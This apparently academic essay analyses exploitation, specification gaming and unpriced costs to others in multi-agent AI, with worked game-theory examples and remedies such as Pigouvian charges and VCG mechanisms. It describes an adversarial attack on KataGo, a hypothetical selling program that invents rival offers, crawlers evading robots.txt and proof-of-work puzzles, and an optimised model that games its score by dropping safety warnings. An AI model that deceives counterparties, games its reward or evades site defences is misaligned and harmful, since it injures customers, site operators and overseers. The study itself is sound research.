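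But ignorance and pressure don't always make a price unfair. A person who left lunch at home will pay more for a sandwich, and the shopkeeper does nothing wrong by selling it. Universities charge for knowledge that their students lack. Whether a price is unfair seems to depend on how strong the pressure is and where it came from. Paying extra because someone stole your lunch is different from paying extra because you forgot it. The encyclopedia suggests that we might therefore first have to decide which distributions of pressure and information are just. On this objection, Wertheimer's market, which was supposed to supply a standard of fairness, already requires one.

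Others deny that such deals are wrong. Richard, in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price*, calls their premise the nonworseness claim and discusses it for wages. According to this claim, if an employer has no duty to hire somebody and both gain from the job, there is nothing wrong with the deal. In the desert case, the claim applies only if the passer-by was free to walk on, which many people would dispute when a life is at stake. The claim is more persuasive when less is at stake.

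### Four cases

The table applies the three meanings to four cases. The last column concerns the designer of the agent that gains.

| Case | Strategic? | Proxy? | Unfair? | Would the designer object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A poker bluff | If the opponent folds too often | No | No | No |
| The ring attack on KataGo | Yes | Arguably | No | No |
| A low offer to a desperate seller | Not necessarily | No | Yes, by Wertheimer's standard | Depends on the designer |
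| A false statement in a negotiation | Yes, if it works on the listener | Only if it distorts a measure | Yes | Usually |

Suppose a poker player with a hopeless hand bets $100 into a pot of $100. The bluff wins $100 if the opponent folds and loses $100 otherwise, so it breaks even against someone who folds half the time. Against someone who folds 70% of the time, it earns 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = $40 on average. The bluff exploits a weakness only in the second case, and good players sometimes bluff even against opponents with no weakness. All the players accepted rules that allow bluffing, and a designer of a poker program would be disappointed if it never bluffed.

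The attack on the Go program KataGo is a clear case of strategic exploitation. It is arguably also proxy exploitation, because KataGo chooses moves by estimating its chance of winning, and the attacker led it into positions where that estimate was badly wrong. The attacker's designers wanted it to do this, and they gave game records to KataGo's developer for use in training.

In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a traveller whose hotel room has been burgled needs cash at once. She would sell her phone for as little as $100, though with more time she might get as much as $1,000. The only buyer at hand will pay up to $200. At $150, each gains $50 compared with no deal. The price fails Wertheimer's test because it is far below what she could get without the pressure. Yet the buyer profits from a weakness in her situation, not necessarily one in her policy, since accepting may be the best thing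 she can do that night. If a buying program made the offer, some firms would be pleased with the bargain and others ashamed of it.

A selling program falsely tells a customer that someone else has offered $900, and the customer raises a bid from $800 to $910. The program has exploited the customer's policy of believing what sellers say. It would also be proxy exploitation if the invented offer entered a price index that the customer's software used. The lie misleads the other side, as a bluff does, but the customer never agreed to a game in which sellers may invent offers. Most firms would object to the lie, if only because they could be sued for fraud. A negotiating program trained only on profit has no such reason to avoid it.

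The encyclopedia leaves open whether anyone can exploit another person by mistake. If unfair exploitation requires a bad intention, a program without intentions can't commit it, even though the customer still pays the extra money. The program's owner could still unfairly exploit the customer by using the program.

### When exploitation is a specification failure

Specification gaming depends on what the designer intended, so exploitation is a specification failure only if the designer, or someone the designer answers to, did not want it.

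Neither harm to the other side nor unfairness works well as a test for failure. If harm were enough, every game of chess that a program won would count as a failure. A swindler's program that swindles people as intended is unfair, but the fault lies with the swindler, and a better reward function would only make the program swindle more effectively.

The Go attacker shows why specification gaming has to be judged against the designer's purpose. Wang and colleagues wanted to find a weakness, and their attacker did what they wanted. A company that wants a strong Go program could reward it for beating one frozen copy of KataGo, end up with the same policy and a 97% win rate, and then discover that its program loses to beginners. That would be specification gaming, even though the moves and the reward are the same. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*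 warns that tests against fixed opponents can favour brittle agents.

To count as specification gaming, a behaviour must meet the criterion, and the reward must also have favoured it. If an agent cheats customers even though its reward properly penalised cheating, the fault lies in the training rather than the reward.

"Those the designer answers to" means the people entitled to decide what the designer should build, such as an employer, a client or a legislature. An engineer may be pleased that a buying program pressures desperate sellers into accepting low prices, but if the firm has a policy against it, the program has failed the firm's specification. Under this clause, a designer also can't make a program count as a success by approving of its illegal behaviour afterwards.

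Designers often have no view about a behaviour until they see it, and it is easy to approve of an unexpected behaviour in hindsight if it succeeded. It helps to write down the intended result beforehand. Phan and colleagues did this for the chess and Go tasks in *CheatBench* by recording that the tournament was meant to evaluate the agent's own playing ability. The rules did not explicitly forbid help from a game engine, but because the purpose was recorded, one can still say that an agent that wins by consulting an engine has not achieved the intended result.

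A harder problem is that a designer may want behavior that outsiders reject. Suppose a resale firm trains a buying program to maximize profit and finds that it makes its lowest offers to people who mention an emergency. The managers and owners approve, and no law forbids it. Nothing has gone wrong with the specification under the criterion, even though the program exploits the sellers by Wertheimer's standard.

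It seems better to ask separately whether the program did what its owners wanted and whether they should have wanted it than to count the sellers among those the designer answers to. If the sellers counted, we would need a reason to exclude the losing chess player, or the rival shop that loses customers to lower prices. Deciding whose objections matter takes a standard of fairness, on which philosophers disagree. Engineers can correct a mismatch between the reward and the firm's wishes. If the wishes themselves are the problem, the firm has no reason to ask engineers for a correction, and pressure has to come from customers, courts or lawmakers.

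Even then, it doesn't follow that outsiders should stop every exploitative deal. Wertheimer treats whether exploitation is permissible and whether third parties should intervene as separate questions. A law forbidding the sale at $150 would protect the traveller from an unfair price, but with no other buyer in town, it would also leave her without cash for the night.

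## Why task rewards leave out costs to others

Suppose a buying program persuades a stranded traveller to sell her phone for $150 instead of $200. The program's owner saves $50 and the traveller loses $50. If the program's reward is its owner's profit, the saving affects its training but her loss does not.

### Splitting a change in welfare

Suppose agent i switches to a new policy and all the other agents keep theirs. Welfare W then changes by

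ΔW = ΔJᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ΔJⱼ,

where ΔJᵢ is the change in agent i's own return and the sum adds up the changes for everyone else. If the sum is negative, the others have lost on balance, and the size of that loss is the net social cost of the switch.

Training on a task reward follows ΔJᵢ alone. A policy-gradient method adjusts the numbers θᵢ that define the agent's policy in the direction that raises its own return fastest, ∂Jᵢ/∂θᵢ. An update that aimed at welfare would follow

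∂Jᵢ/∂θᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ∂Jⱼ/∂θᵢ.

The other agents' returns also depend on θᵢ, but the update on a task reward contains no estimate of how.

In the phone example, the traveller loses $50 and the other person gains $50, so welfare stays the same even though the traveller bears a social cost. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator raises the defector's return by 2 and lowers the cooperator's by 3, so welfare falls by 1.

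Economists call this kind of effect an externality. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025) write in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* that one arises when an agent doesn't pay an appropriate cost for an action that benefits it and harms others, in particular others who had no part in the decision. Their examples are pollution, overfishing and traffic.

Leaving others out of an agent's reward does no harm when their interests align with the agent's. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter whose partner is already hunting the stag gains 1 point by switching from hares to the stag, and the partner gains 4. An agent trained only on its own return learns to make this switch. Training goes wrong when the agent makes a switch that benefits it less than it harms the others, or passes up one that would harm it a little and help them a lot.

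### Two agents and a shared resource

Suppose two agents share a resource, such as a fishing ground. Each chooses how much to take, and every unit is worth 12 minus the total taken. An agent that takes x while the other takes y earns x(12 − x − y).

For a given y, this is highest where its slope, 12 − 2x − y, equals zero, so the best response is x = (12 − y)/2. Both agents play a best response only when each takes 4, and each then earns 4 × 4 = 16.

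If the agents wanted the largest joint return, they would choose the total T that maximises T(12 − T). That total is 6, or 3 each, and each agent would earn 18.

| Agent 1 takes | Agent 2 takes | Value of a unit | Agent 1 earns | Agent 2 earns | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 32 |

If each agent is taking 3 units and agent 1 takes one more, the extra unit is worth 5 to agent 1 but lowers the value of every other unit by 1. Agent 1 loses 3 on the units it was already taking, so it gains 2 overall. Agent 2 also loses 3 on its units. Agent 1's return includes its own loss but not agent 2's equal loss.

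When both agents are at 4 units, an agent that gave up one would lower its own return by 1 and raise the other's by 4. An agent trained on its own return won't learn to do this, because it would be slightly worse off.

The problem grows with the number of agents because each bears a smaller share of the damage it does. With n selfish agents, each takes 12/(n + 1). Five agents take 2 each and earn a total of 20, while eleven take 1 each and earn a total of 11. The best joint return is 36 for any number of agents.

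Foresight doesn't solve this problem. Suppose agent 1 moves first and knows exactly how agent 2 will respond. Agent 1 does best by taking 6, because agent 2 then takes only 3. Agent 1 earns 18 and agent 2 earns 9, so welfare drops to 27, lower than when neither agent had foresight.

All of these totals count only the two agents. The same formula describes two firms that sell x and y units at a price of 12 minus the total, T. The economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published this model in 1838. The buyers' gain, which is the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay, is T²/2. If the firms sell 3 units each, the buyers gain 18 and everyone together gains 54. If the firms sell 4 each, the buyers gain 32 and everyone together gains 64. Selfish play is worse for the firms but better for the whole group, so a designer has to decide whose returns count before calling selfish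 play a failure.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would specify what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance, but economists and lawyers have long recognised that people can rarely write one. For example, a contract might read "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" without specifying what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

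Rewards have gaps for the same reasons contracts do. Drafters don't think of everything, and thinking harder takes time they would rather spend elsewhere. Courts can't verify some of the facts that matter, just as engineers can't build some quantities into a reward. Drafters may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

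Gaps in a contract do less harm when both parties are people. Suppose a firm pays a mover for each box carried across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the mover walks around it because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job, damaging their reputation or feeling ashamed. Courts and customs in effect add a term to the contract, as both sides expected when they made it. A robot's reward per box includes no such term, so the robot knocks over the vase if the shortest route runs through it.

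A penalty for broken vases would not fix the reward in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, so nobody cares about the vase. Then they imagine that the vase is sacred to those patients, who believe that breaking it would hinder their recovery. They conjecture that an agent needs a way to consult the norms around it, as the mover does, and that designers can't simply write the norms in.

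The comparison somewhat overstates how well laws and norms restrain people. Firms with full access to courts and customs still pollute and overfish, often because the people they harm are scattered or can't prove the damage. Norms fill some gaps in human contracts, and they work best when the injured party can complain to someone. The robot in the example is also simpler than a language model. A language model is trained on a lot of text about vases and can probably predict what the mover would do, but it may not do the same.

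### Losses that are hard to measure or absent from training

Even a designer who considers the other parties may have no way to score their losses. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use driving as an example. It is fairly easy to reward a car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, and much harder to reward it for making room for other drivers so that traffic flows.

A garage that pays its mechanics for each repair gives them a reason to recommend unnecessary ones, and it can count repairs more easily than it can check whether a diagnosis was honest. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only part of a job, it can be better to weaken the reward for that part, because a strong reward draws effort away from the rest. By the same reasoning, engineers who want a self-driving car to be considerate may need to give it a smaller reward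 for speed than they could.

Measuring harm to others is even harder when many agents are all learning. Ng and colleagues note that a 2018 review listed this problem as open, and they offer only a partial answer. To charge agents for the harm they do, an authority would need to know the cost per unit of harm quite accurately.

Developers usually train and test agents alone, so they don't see the costs to others that a task reward leaves out. When a robot trains in an empty room, no other agent's return can change, so ΔW equals ΔJᵢ and the task reward leaves nothing out. Testing the robot in the same room won't reveal a problem either. It meets other agents only when it is deployed, after it has learned its policy without them.

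And some designers, like the resale firm whose managers approved of low offers to desperate sellers, have no wish to include the others.

### What optimisation does to whatever the reward omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, leaving something out of the reward has a much worse result than leaving it to chance.

In their model, the designer cares about L attributes of the world, and utility rises continuously with each of them. The designer gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, so the possible states are those with C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that rises with every attribute. When C(s) = 0, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

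Their first theorem applies to any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes. If the robot's optimisation settles on some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the optimisation would not yet have settled.

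Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content, whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the floors are zero, and revenue and engagement start at 1 each while diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, it can pass through the best possible state, which has 5 of everything and a utility of 20. Someone who watched only the early results would see both the proxy and utility improve. But the system continues because the proxy can still rise, and it ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, for a utility of about 14.1.

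This loss is limited because the floors are at zero. If all four attributes had started at 1, the final state would have been an improvement. The second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. If this holds, for any u and any incomplete proxy of the kind described, a low enough floor on an omitted attribute guarantees that full optimisation brings utility down to u or below. Without the condition, the guarantee fails for some proxies. Diminishing returns, where each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resources it uses, help to satisfy the condition.

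Skalse and colleagues' theorem is about whether switching from one available policy to another can be harmful, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove where a robot ends up if it keeps optimising.

The attributes a task reward omits can include other agents' returns. In the fishing example, an agent that could set both amounts and cared only about its own return would take 6 and allow the other agent nothing. It would earn 36 and leave the other with 0, as the first theorem predicts. If the designer measures welfare by adding up returns, welfare is 36, the highest possible, so the designer has lost nothing. The second theorem's condition fails for such a sum. The outcome is bad only for a designer who thinks a point is worth more to someone who has few.

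An agent that controls only its own amount does less damage. If the other agent keeps taking 3, the selfish agent does best by taking 4.5, and the other still earns 13.5. Taking more than 4.5 would lower both agents' earnings. The theorems describe a robot that can turn any loss elsewhere into a gain for its proxy, and most agents today have far less control over their surroundings. The results become more relevant as agents gain more control.

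Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. In the first, the robot keeps every omitted attribute unchanged. A suitably chosen proxy then rises only when utility does, but the robot has to protect many things that nobody has written down. In the second, the designer keeps revising the proxy. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to react.

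### Crawlers and small code-hosting sites

The crawlers that Piche and colleagues give as an example of a social dilemma have imposed such costs in practice. In early 2025, SourceHut (2025), a small company that hosts code, logged two weeks of disruption from crawlers collecting data for language models. Its staff put off new features and support emails to work on defences. Its founder, Drew DeVault, reported in *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (2025) that crawlers took up between 20% and 100% of his working time in any given week. In June 2026, crawlers got past the usual defences, and SourceHut (2026) switched off many of its web pages for a time, which also affected ordinary users.

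*Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026) reports that git.kernel.org, which publishes the source code of Linux, receives about 6 million requests a day for individual commits, the records of single changes to the code. Ryabitsev estimates that only about 2% of the traffic is legitimate. The site uses 14 to 16 of its 90 processor cores solely to prepare pages for crawlers.

Very little of this work is necessary. Anyone can copy the entire history of the code with one standard command, but the crawlers request it page by page, across about 922 near-identical copies of the same 1.48 million commits. Copying the history would probably be cheaper for the crawlers' owners as well, so much of the damage doesn't benefit them. But the site pays for the processors, so the owners have little reason to look for a better method.

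In this case, a norm also failed to make up for what the reward left out. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to list the pages crawlers should leave alone, and crawlers used to obey it. According to Ryabitsev, many now identify themselves as ordinary browsers and send a few requests from each of millions of home internet addresses, so the site can't usefully block them. The administrators then made each visitor's computer solve a small puzzle. The crawlers stayed away for some months, then came back able to solve it. A harder puzzle kept them away for a few more months, but it also made visitors wait while their phones grew warm. About a third of the requests for commits now come with a solved puzzle.

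These accounts come from the hosts themselves, who can't identify most of the crawlers. Ryabitsev says his 2% rests on generous assumptions. There is also no sign that reinforcement learning produced the crawlers' behaviour. An ordinary program written to collect as many pages as possible would do the same, because its objective leaves out the same costs. People who never use a language model also bear some of these costs, as Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl (2026) complain in *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* on behalf of Codeberg, a non-profit code host.

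### Paying to warn another agent

A task reward can also leave out a benefit to others. In the single-author preprint *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tests whether language models will make a sacrifice to help another agent when most of the benefit goes to others. Its Dialogue Moral Hazard Game is based on Holmström's 1982 theory of teams, in which each member bears the full burden of an effort but receives only a share of what it produces.

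In the two-agent version, each agent chooses among several options with known values, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which. To do so, it must incur a query cost, k, and give up the chance to earn 0.35 points by answering an easy question of its own. It can then post a warning. The team succeeds if both agents choose their best safe option.

To isolate the incentive, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script, so that the team always succeeded if the model being tested made the query and always failed if it didn't. Success was worth 1 point in total, of which the model received a share α. Its own gain from helping was therefore

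α − 0.35 − k.

Helping raises the model's payoff only if its share is above 0.35 + k, where k is the query cost. With a query cost of 0.10, the threshold is 45%. A model with a share of 30% would lose 0.15 by helping, so it would refuse if it maximized only its own payoff, even though helping would give its partner 0.70 and raise welfare by 0.55.

Malenfant tested each model on 3,015 decisions, with nine query costs and a range of shares. Three models switched from refusing to helping very close to the predicted threshold. The last two columns show how often each model helped when helping would lose it 0.05 points and when helping would earn it 0.05 points.

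| Model | Average error in the threshold | Helped at a small loss | Helped at a small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% |

Two of the models often helped even when doing so lowered their own payoff. Across all such cases, Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3% and Fable 5 in 97.9%. Both understood the payoffs, since they correctly answered every question about which action had the higher payoff. In some of their written explanations, they acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

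Opus helped in only 14.8% of cases when the loss was small, so it must have helped more often when the loss was larger. A simple trade-off between its own points and its partner's would not produce this pattern.

These models had not been trained on this game's payoffs and only read them in a prompt, so their willingness to help at a loss must come largely from earlier training, perhaps on human writing or, later, in how to behave. It works somewhat like the mover's unwritten duty to spare the vase. But the experiment can't show which part of the training produced it, and the models differ greatly. Sol understood the payoffs as well as Fable did but followed them almost exactly. Sol may have taken the stated payoffs as its instructions, so this need not mean that it is selfish.

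How often a model helps also depends on the set-up. When the models played the whole game with no scripted partner, at a query cost of 0.10, Fable made the query 26.7% of the time and its teams never succeeded, while Sol made it every time and its teams always succeeded. A high rate of helping in one set-up is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave in another.

Malenfant then used GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its past attempts and their scores and rewrites its own instructions. The score covered both agents and included a large bonus for team success. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The unsafe option always had the highest stated value, so the model learned to pick the next best and no longer needed warnings.

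This hurt no one as long as the pattern held. When Malenfant made the unsafe option independent of its stated value, success fell to 12.5%, and when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one, it fell to zero. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded 89.1% of the time in the first condition and 100% in the second. The score included the other agent's success but not the warnings that would have kept the team safe after the pattern changed.

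Malenfant also tried training on sets of cases that looked identical but hid different dangers, and rewarding a query only if it improved the result. Muse then made the query every time and succeeded in all three conditions. So optimisation can strengthen or remove a helpful habit, depending on what the score rewards. A task reward does not reinforce such a habit, and Piche and colleagues found that language models that began cooperative became greedy when trained on task rewards.

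## Putting the cost to others back into the reward

If training goes wrong because the reward leaves out what others lose, the obvious fix is to include those losses. Someone can penalize the agent for the harm it does, ask the other agents what they stand to lose, add their rewards to its own, or let them reward it for behaving better. Each of these methods has had some success in small games. Outside those games, somebody has to decide whose losses count, measure them, and get the agents and their owners to comply.

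### A charge equal to the harm

In the shared-resource game, two selfish agents take 4 units each, although both would earn more if each took 3. When both take 3, one more unit costs the other agent 3. Suppose a regulator therefore charges 3 for every unit. An agent that takes x while the other takes y now earns

x(12 − x − y) − 3x.

Each agent's best response falls from (12 − y)/2 to (9 − y)/2, and both agents play a best response only when each takes 3. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou.

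Each agent now earns 18 from the resource and pays 9 in fees. That leaves it with 9, less than the 16 it had before the charge, so the fees should probably be returned. A fixed payment of 9 to each agent would leave both with 18. Splitting the fees equally would work less well, because each agent would get back half of every fee it paid. The charge would in effect be 1.5, and each agent would take 3.5.

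To set the fee, the regulator has to know the harm at the point where the agents should end up, which may differ from the harm today. When both agents take 4, an extra unit reduces the other agent's earnings by 4, but a fee of 4 would make each take only 2⅔. The right fee also depends on the number of agents (it is about 5.45 with eleven of them) and on the value of the resource (it is 2 if a unit is worth 8 minus the total taken). Even a wrong fee can help, though. A fee of 4 brings joint earnings, before fees, to 35.6 out of a possible 36, compared with 32 when there is no fee.

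In a worked example by Ng and colleagues, two imaginary oil refineries emit 302,664 tons of greenhouse gas a day if pollution is free, and under 29,000 if each ton costs them $190. The difficult part is working out the $190 figure, which takes a lot of economic modelling.

The regulator also has to decide whose losses count. If the agents are two firms selling to the public, a regulator who charges a fee of 3 is in effect enforcing a cartel. The fee cuts each firm's sales to 3, and the buyers lose more than the firms gain.

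Governments tax petrol and carbon emissions, so such a charge is practical when the harm is easy to measure and the payer is easy to find. A code-hosting site overloaded by crawlers may know only roughly what each request costs it, and it can't bill a crawler that poses as millions of home users. Puzzles like those on git.kernel.org are a crude substitute, since they make the requester's computer do extra work for each request but don't compensate the site.

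Even if the owner is billed, the charge may not affect the agent's reward. A crawler trained on profit would learn from the charge, but one trained on the number of pages collected would not, unless its owner noticed the bill and changed the reward.

### Asking the agents what they would lose

A regulator who doesn't know the harm could ask the agents, but those who want the extra unit would exaggerate its value, and those harmed by it would exaggerate the damage. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism sets payments so that no agent gains by lying on its own. Ng and colleagues propose using it at every step of an environment with several learning agents.

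Suppose the agents have to settle on one of several alternatives. Agent i's valuation, vᵢ(a), is what alternative a is worth to it. The mechanism works as follows:

1. Each agent reports its valuation of every alternative.
2. The mechanism chooses a*, the alternative with the highest total reported value.
3. Each agent makes a pivot payment, pᵢ = maxᵦ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(b) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a*).

The first term of the payment is the most total value the others could have had if the mechanism had ignored agent i, and the second is the total value they actually get. An agent therefore pays the value the others lose because of its presence, and pays nothing if the decision would have been the same without it. In an auction for one item where the top bids are 100 and 90, the winner pays 90, because the item was worth that much to the runner-up.

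Why is it best to tell the truth? Agent i's net gain is vᵢ(a*) − pᵢ, which works out as

vᵢ(a*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a*) − maxᵦ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(b).

The last term depends only on the others' reports, so agent i can't change it. The rest is the total value of the chosen alternative, counting agent i's true valuation. Agent i's reward is therefore highest when that total is highest, and if it reports truthfully, the mechanism picks the alternative with the highest total. A false report can only lead to an alternative with the same total or a lower one.

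Now let the mechanism decide whether agent 1 may take one more unit when both agents are taking 3.

| Alternative | Worth to agent 1 | Worth to agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the extra unit | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Refuse it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mechanism refuses the unit, because the total is 0 without it and −1 with it. Agent 1 pays nothing, since agent 2 would have had the same result without agent 1. If agent 2 had been absent, the mechanism would have allowed the unit and agent 1 would have gained 2. So agent 2 pays 2, even though it is the agent the unit would have harmed.

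Lying doesn't help either of them. If agent 2 claims it would lose only 1, it pays nothing, but the mechanism allows the unit and agent 2 loses 3. If agent 1 claims the unit is worth 5, it gets the unit, pays 3 for the harm and ends up 1 point worse off.

The decision is the right one for the two agents' welfare, but many people would find agent 2's bill outrageous. Agent 2 pays because the pivot payment charges an agent for changing the decision. The calculation doesn't consider whether agent 2 had a right to be left alone.

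A designer can give agent 2 that right by changing the payments. The mechanism stays truthful if the designer replaces the first term of pᵢ with any other quantity that doesn't depend on agent i's own report. For example, the designer can choose a quantity that makes everyone's payment zero when the mechanism refuses the unit. Agent 1 would then pay 3 to take the unit, and agent 2 would receive whatever the unit was worth to agent 1. At the values in the table, the mechanism still refuses the unit, and agent 2 pays nothing. But if the unit were worth 5 to agent 1, agent 1 would pay 3, agent 2 would receive 5, and someone else would have to supply the remaining 2.

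Ng and colleagues find the same problem in a sale. Under the pivot payment, an owner who values a good more than the buyer does keeps it but has to pay the buyer's valuation. They offer two solutions, both of which need a subsidy. One resembles the rule above, and in the other the mechanism buys the good first and then auctions it.

They also show that truthful agents never lose by taking part if all valuations are zero or more. Agent 2's valuation of −3 breaks this condition, and agent 2 ends up losing 2 points. We can easily restore the condition by valuing refusal at 3 and the extra unit at 0 for agent 2. The decision and the payment stay the same, but agent 2 now appears to gain 1 point. The guarantee therefore depends on which outcome is valued at zero, and that choice again depends on what agent 2 was entitled to.

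The mechanism counts the losses only of agents that can submit a valuation, and it relies on those agents to know their own valuations. Agents that are still learning have only estimates, and Ng and colleagues cite work that found truthfulness harder to achieve in that case. Agents also have to agree on what quantity they are reporting. In one of the paper's examples, two agents want a treasure at the end of a tunnel that only one can enter, and the treasure is worth 100 to the first agent and 90 to the second. If both report these numbers, the first agent goes in and pays 90. If the first agent instead deducts the payment it expects and reports only 10, the mechanism sends in the second agent, which values the treasure less.

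The proof of truthfulness covers only one agent lying at a time, and two agents who lie together can do much better. Suppose an action is worth 2 each to two agents and reduces a third agent's reward by 5. Honest reports add up to −1, so the mechanism blocks the action. If the first two agents both claim 10, the total is 15 and the mechanism allows it. Neither liar pays anything, because the other's false report alone would have been enough to get the action allowed. Ng and colleagues describe a variant designed to withstand collusion.

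The mechanism also needs somebody who can block an action and collect the money. An online marketplace can do this to the programs that trade on it, but Ng and colleagues concede that there is no fundamental way to impose it on powerful agents outside platforms built for the purpose.

### Rewards that include the other agents

A designer can also build concern for others into the reward. The simplest way is to give every agent the sum of all the agents' rewards. In the shared-resource game, each agent's best response is then to bring the total taken to 6. The agents can do this by taking 3 each or by taking 6 and 0, so the sum doesn't determine how they split the resource. If only one agent trains on the sum, its selfish partner takes all 6.

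Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, give further reasons to avoid summed rewards. With a summed reward, an agent gets credit for others' work, which makes it hard to learn what its own actions achieved, and the problem gets worse as the group grows. Agents also adapt too closely to the partners they trained with. Finally, the designer may not have access to everyone's rewards, for instance because they are private.

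It also matters whose interests the sum includes. Ng and colleagues simulated two refineries whose learning agents bid for a fixed number of pollution permits. When each agent's reward was its own profit, the average price settled at $100 a permit. When the reward was their joint profit, the agents drove the price to zero without communicating. The limit on pollution held, but the seller of the permits, whose revenue was not in the sum, got nothing. Even a sum that includes everyone can weaken a helpful habit, as the team score did in Malenfant's experiment.

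Hughes and colleagues preferred a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 to explain why people in laboratory games give up money to avoid unequal outcomes. With two agents, agent 1's reward becomes

r₁ − α·max(r₂ − r₁, 0) − β·max(r₁ − r₂, 0).

The α term penalises an agent for having less than the other agent, a crude model of envy, and the β term penalises it for having more, a crude model of guilt. With more than two agents, each term averages over all the others.

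In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the other gets 0, so guilt reduces the defector's reward to 5 − 5β. If β is above 0.4, this is less than the 3 points for mutual cooperation, and greed is no longer a motive to defect. Fear remains a motive, because an agent that cooperates with a defector gets 0, and envy lowers that further. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium.

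The formula also penalises inequality, which is not the same as harm. Two agents that each take 4 units from the shared resource harm each other, but they earn the same, so both penalty terms are zero. If only one agent cut back, it would earn less and also incur the envy penalty.

Hughes and colleagues tested the idea on groups of five agents in two games about collecting apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and if the agents pick a patch bare, it never grows back. In both games, an agent could give up 1 point to take 50 points away from another. Agents rewarded only for their own apples did badly in both games.

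Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned the river. Envy didn't help in Cleanup but worked in Harvest, where a single envious agent fined the others enough to keep the apples growing, though the group lost a large part of its gains to the fines. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", because the method needs nearly everyone in the group to be guilty.

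These agents could see a running record of every other agent's rewards. Companies rarely publish such a record for their programs. If agents reported their own rewards, an agent would get better treatment by understating them. Each developer would also have to adopt the formula voluntarily, knowing that its agent might meet others without it.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, reward an agent for leaving the world in a state where others can do well. When it finishes its task in state s′, it receives an extra reward of

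α₂·V(s′),

less any discount, where V(s′) is an estimate of the return that others can expect from then on. The weight α₂ is the "caring coefficient", and at zero the agent is an ordinary selfish one. In a more cautious version, the agent receives α₂·min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the state in which it started. It then loses reward for making others worse off but gains none for making them better off.

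The two versions can lead to different behaviour. In one example, several agents want to play with a doll, and the first agent decides where to leave it. The agent moves the doll closer to most of the others under the full version, but leaves it where it was under the cautious version, because moving it would make things worse for one of them.

In another experiment, two agents each needed the only key to a factory. Both acted at the same time, so the considerate agent received α₂ times the other's reward as the game went on. The other agent followed a fixed policy.

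| Weight α₂ | What the considerate agent does | Its return | The other's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The considerate agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so any weight above 1/90 is enough to make it return the key. This suggests that a designer can prevent the most wasteful kinds of harm without knowing the right weight precisely.

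A high weight can also cause harm. In a third example, one agent has a garden on the shortest path to an exit and loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. The considerate agent walks around the garden when it puts a weight of 1 on the gardener, but at a weight of 10 it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces a third agent to take the longer route.

An agent can also game the extra reward. If it expects a penalty when it finishes, it may put the penalty off by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this won't happen if the agent loses reward at every step, later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and the agent can guarantee that it will finish.

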